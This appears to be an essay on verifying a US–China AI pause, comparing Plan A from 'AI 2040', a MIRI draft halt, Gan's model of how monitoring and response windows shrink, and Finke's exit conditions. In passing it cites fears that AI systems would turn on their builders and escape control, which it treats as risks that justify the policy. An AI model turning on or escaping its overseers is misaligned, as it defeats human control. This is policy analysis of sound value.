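Openness would also make cheating at declared sites easier to notice. Kokotajlo points out that auditors who visit once a month give a company a month to misbehave between visits, and may not recognise dangerous work when they see it. If companies published their research logs continuously, rival companies and foreign governments could check them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that openness would help people learn which work is dangerous, so they could stop doing it.

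Whether to publish algorithmic improvements probably depends on how many chips remain hidden. If inspectors have found nearly all the chips, publishing would help a secret project little, and the extra scrutiny is worth having. If 5% or more are missing, publishing every improvement would give a secret project the algorithms it lacked. Governments could begin by publishing safety research and the capabilities of companies' models, and withhold methods that sharply reduce the compute needed for training until they trust the chip count.

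### Who decides what the evidence means?

Another critic thinks detection is most likely to fail because of how officials behave. Satellites and meters produce evidence, but officials decide whether a missing shipment is a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project. In *AI 2040*'s own examples of failure, the monitoring often works and the people in charge explain the warning away. A defender could reply that the plan relies on incentives instead of character, since each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. The critic answers that this threat can deter deliberate cheating but can't stop officials who find the truth inconvenient from misreading ambiguous evidence.

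The history of inspections supports the critic. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one, though members have accused one another of serious violations. A government that demands an inspection risks a diplomatic quarrel, and embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

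The critic wants officials to commit publicly to honesty and to repairing their mistakes, which seems a weak remedy for this kind of pressure. Making inspections routine would help more. The two governments could agree that a certain number of missing chips, or an unexplained load of more than 10 MW, automatically leads to an inspection, and each could have a yearly quota of inspections that it need not justify. The INF and START treaties gave each side such quotas for declared missile sites, so asking for an inspection was not an accusation. Quotas for undeclared buildings would be harder to negotiate, because some of those buildings would hold military secrets unrelated to AI.

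## Would a verified pause preserve the lead?

An agreement could end the United States' lead even if nobody cheated, because the two countries' relative capability and compute would depend on its terms. The two most detailed proposals for a verified pause would both give up the American lead. One would do so deliberately, to keep any country from monopolising AI, and the other as a trade-off for stopping the race.

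### Plan A and the "enforced tie"

*AI 2040* recommends a course of action called Plan A. When the AI Futures Project released the scenario in July 2026, it stressed that the plan was what should happen, not what will. In the scenario, companies would reach superintelligence in about 2030 if they kept racing, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's term for the deal, a "verified slowdown".

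The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that the other country's auditors can enter. Companies publish how they train their models. In the early 2030s they build stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. In about 2035 they stop, when AI is roughly as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe before restarting in 2040.

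Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks China would agree because it is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would be in its favour. Plan A limits economic growth as well as models, because if two economies started level and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe a growth cap of one doubling a year, which countries enforce by trading permits for compute.

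Kokotajlo wants other countries to catch up. He told Lawfare that even several leading AI companies could become a monopoly if they are all in one country, because its government could nationalise them. His team compares Plan A with four alternatives, which differ in their effect on an American lead he estimates at about six months.

| Plan | What the United States does | Effect on its lead |
|---|---|---|
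| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed | Tries to extend it |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety | Spends most of it |
| B | Slows down, and holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Tries to lengthen it by force |
| A | Makes a deal with China and opens up research | Gives it up over several years |
| S | Joins other countries in shutting down frontier development | Gives up the means to renew it |

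Plan A would greatly reduce the American lead in compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. Planned Obsolescence, which supports the plan, concedes that publishing all research would also mean giving up "a huge chunk" of the American lead.

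### Would either country accept a tie?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan avoids the real bargaining problem. Access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

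A critic of *AI 2040* doubts that China would want the deal even on these generous terms. China leads the United States in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and it may not believe that being eight months behind in AI models would leave it powerless. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. That is true, but both governments would have to agree, so the best time to negotiate would be when neither was confident of winning.

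Kokotajlo argues to Americans that the lead is worth less than they think. He thinks a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, and that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. Both dangers are very unlikely with a nuclear arsenal. His argument will persuade only a government that shares his fears. How much the United States would lose also depends on why it wants the lead. A tie would be enough to stop China from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but not to let democracies set the rules for AI.

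The plan is also vague about who would set the ceiling. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic objects that this is not a procedure, and that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes. Any voting rule that suited one would probably be unacceptable to the other. The AI Futures Project answered that it would welcome a better structure, and that open research would be a big improvement on today even without one. That answer is fair but incomplete, because every decision to raise the ceiling, or to ban a method that one country is better at, would change the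 two countries' relative position.

Semafor wrote that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders setting politics aside. The plan's authors put the chance of it or something similar happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because slower American progress would slow Chinese labs too.

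### What if the deal collapsed?

Plan A stops the race but lets the world's compute keep growing. Forethought estimates that compute grows about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with far more chips, a build-up Forethought calls "dry tinder". It uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the last stretch to superintelligence about five times faster. A stretch that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of about three times faster. The same stretch would then take six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which is still far too fast for governments to follow.

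China would enter that race with the same algorithms as the United States and more than half as many chips. Forethought thinks China could very plausibly win, given its industrial strength. But Forethought does not consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because it thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

The AI Futures Project's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would be built in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. New Chinese data centres would be built in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, each could destroy what the other had built since the deal began. Both would also keep chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the proportions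 that held before the deal. If the deal collapsed, the United States would therefore get back its ten-to-one advantage in compute, but not its lead in algorithms.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing with the data centres it had and starting an exchange that would destroy both countries' data centres. The exchange would return China to a tenth of American compute, so China has especially little reason to start it. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The critic of *AI 2040* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a dash to superintelligence.

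Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite policy of banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Much less compute would then build up that could fuel a sudden burst of AI progress. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and the policy would give up the plentiful compute that lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read. Freezing compute would also preserve the American advantage in chips, making the policy more acceptable to Washington but, if Friedman is right, less acceptable to Beijing.

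### A halt with no restart date

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop the advance of general AI instead of managing it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A data centre with 30,000 H200s could reach the upper limit in one day. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council in charge.

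Scher and colleagues say plainly that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would lose its means of staying ahead, because extra compute would no longer produce better models, and China might insist on catching up before the halt began. After that, companies could go on using the models they already had, but Chinese companies could not train larger ones to match those of their U.S. rivals. Scher and colleagues think the lead gives little time in any case. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they want the halt to cover the whole world.

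The halt's weak point is that the chips would still exist, so a government that quit could soon start a large training run. Dismantling chips and factories might extend the time this would take to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because it would also mean losing safe, existing AI.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI down, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project takes the idea of a shutdown seriously but thinks it would be unstable. It thinks an agreement has to keep moving forward and paying people a dividend. They disagree largely about how long a pause between rivals can hold.

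### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models that question mathematically. The model begins with a leader that stops while its follower carries on. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. The gap therefore shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month, and a follower that starts *G*₀ behind catches up after

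*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) months.

The follower learns from the leader more slowly as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from the leader. In the first three months after the leader halts, the follower makes up about two and a half months of the gap. In the last three it makes up less than one, because by then it depends mostly on its own research. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

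Gan assumed both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, taking them from the AI Futures Project, and then calculated what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader for both to be true. That share is 94% if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Distillation makes a large share plausible for Chinese companies, but nobody has measured it.

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would. In Gan's main example, this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. Slowing down alone does little for safety, though, because the follower is still racing. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race and 72% if only the leader slows down that much. If both pause and spend the time on safety research, the chance falls to 27% with a one-year pause and 7% with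 a two-year pause.

These figures assume the danger ends once the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader can then protect everyone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. A pause that preserves the lead may therefore achieve little unless the follower also becomes safer.

### How growing compute shortens the response window

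When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. In Gan's example it doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. If the follower then secretly broke the agreement, it would catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause, compared with 12 months at the start.

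Gan uses the catch-up time to set the response window, which is how long the other side has to find a breach and respond before the violator benefits. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a breach would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later. A government that looked only at the two countries' models would not notice that the window had shrunk.

The model assumes that the follower breaks out with its whole research programme, so it applies to a country that deceives the inspectors at its main data centres. It does not cover a small project on hidden chips, which would probably take years.

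### How much monitoring does a pause need?

Gan next asks when each country would rather keep the agreement than break it. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. Each payoff in the table is the country's stake multiplied by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the loss from developing AI or from waiting.

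| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the choice between pausing and racing is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. If monitoring lets a country discover a breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the victim also does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

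Let *m* be the number of times a month, on average, that monitoring would expose a country that was cheating, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes exposure for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to

*mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The 2.2 is what a cheat gains by escaping exposure, and the 1.5 is what a country gains from a pause compared with a race. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months. At that rate, the monitors have only a 32% chance of exposing a breach in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat's expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

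Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m* in this example. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month, or one every 18 months. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost of monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
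|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

At month 24 the monitors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

Most governments would also want more than deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require an *m* of 0.19 even at the start of the pause, more than three times the level either country would accept.

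### What would make a pause last longer?

The next table shows how far the last workable month moves when Gan changes one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
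| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader | Cannot start |

Cheaper monitoring helps the most. Halving its cost makes the example's 36-month pause hold almost to the end. The calculation no longer applies after month 31.8, because from then on the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. With the assumed 10% risk, this reduction raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then slightly less tempted to cheat and willing to spend slightly more on monitoring. Together, these two changes reduce the shortest workable window from 6.9 months to 5.4.

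Equal compute has the opposite effect. A follower six months behind, but with as many chips as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause could start only if monitoring became much cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be about three and a half months, so 4.4 months would be enough.

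This complicates Plan A, which would give the two countries equally capable models and bring them much closer in compute before a five-year pause. When neither is ahead, a country that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so Gan has to specify how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of progress at full speed, the pause holds for 12.4 months. If it is six months, no pause is possible at this cost of monitoring.

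However, two features of Plan A would lengthen this period. The first is that compute would grow much more slowly during the pause. The AI Futures Project's figures, which Forethought quotes, imply that compute would double about every 18 months in the late 2030s instead of every six. At that rate, Gan's formula for evenly matched countries gives about 31 months instead of 12.4, which is still only about half of the planned five years.

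The threat to destroy compute would also help, if governments believed it. If getting caught left a cheat with 0 instead of 1.0, the shortest workable window in Gan's main example would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and the pause could last about 30 months instead of 19. But the threat would have no effect if Forethought is right that the victim would rather keep its data centres and race.

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only as compute grows, so a ban on new chips would address the cause directly. This supports Forethought's preference for freezing hardware, though in practice better algorithms could shorten the window too.

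### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the results are very sensitive to the values of survival and control, and that no evidence guides those values. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan also tried the 80% chance from the AI Futures Project's scenario. A country that believed this would rather let a rival advance alone than restart and join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The pause could begin only after six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and it would hold only until month 10.4. With a risk of 28%, a pause gains each country so little that they would stop paying for monitoring after a few days. The date of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is more reliable.

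The model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it might leak, so it omits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. If the leaked secrets were worth as much to each country as that money and effort, the total cost would double, and in Gan's example the pause could not start. The model also assumes that every finding is true, but a false alarm might lead one country to end the pause even though its rival had kept its word.

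Gan's follower would also struggle to keep a lead. If it broke out on the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader's paused models but would then have nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader would restart on schedule and still be first to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout benefits the follower in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack or coerce.

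A pace of 13% is what Gan's formula would give a country with less than 2% of the leader's compute, and China has about a tenth. Unless Chinese researchers use their chips much less efficiently than American ones, China would keep more of its speed after drawing level. The United States would then have less room for error than this result implies, since the result suggests that it could pause, miss a Chinese breach entirely and still finish first.

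### How would the pause end?

When the pause ends also affects the countries' relative positions. If the agreement caps compute, raising the cap helps the country with more chips, so that country will probably want to raise it sooner. Finke compares several ways for the parties to decide when to relax such a cap.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it could arrive before AI has become safe to develop, and companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, though governments might reject its opinion. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. If they instead waited for a joint international project, any country whose membership the agreement required could prolong the limits by refusing to join.

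Finke recommends imposing the limits immediately for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limits for another two or let them end. Finke bases the proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries concerned about the ozone layer agreed to study the problem before deciding what to restrict. Finke would impose the restrictions first, because AI moves too fast to study the problem beforehand.

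The MIRI draft sets no date for ending the halt. It suggests lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, and once strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to take over development are in place. Plan A aims for 2040 but would let the pause continue if alignment were still unsolved. It aims to finish within a decade or two because it expects any deal to break down eventually, as START's successor did.

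Gan's results favour shorter terms than any of these. Five years is more than three times as long as the pause holds in the main example. Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart, or requiring inspectors to find breaches faster as the pause goes on. A short term protects the country that complies, because an undiscovered breach leaves it exposed only until the scheduled restart. But companies would always be close to a date on which they might be free to race, which is Finke's objection to fixed dates.

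An open withdrawal is less dangerous to the leader than a secret breach. Under Finke's four-month notice period, both countries could prepare to restart on the same day, so neither would gain a head start, although both would race with more compute than before. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outside country could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936. The United States and China would find that hard to accept if they expected the response window to shrink, since each would give up its right to leave just as the other became able to carry out a secret breach more quickly.
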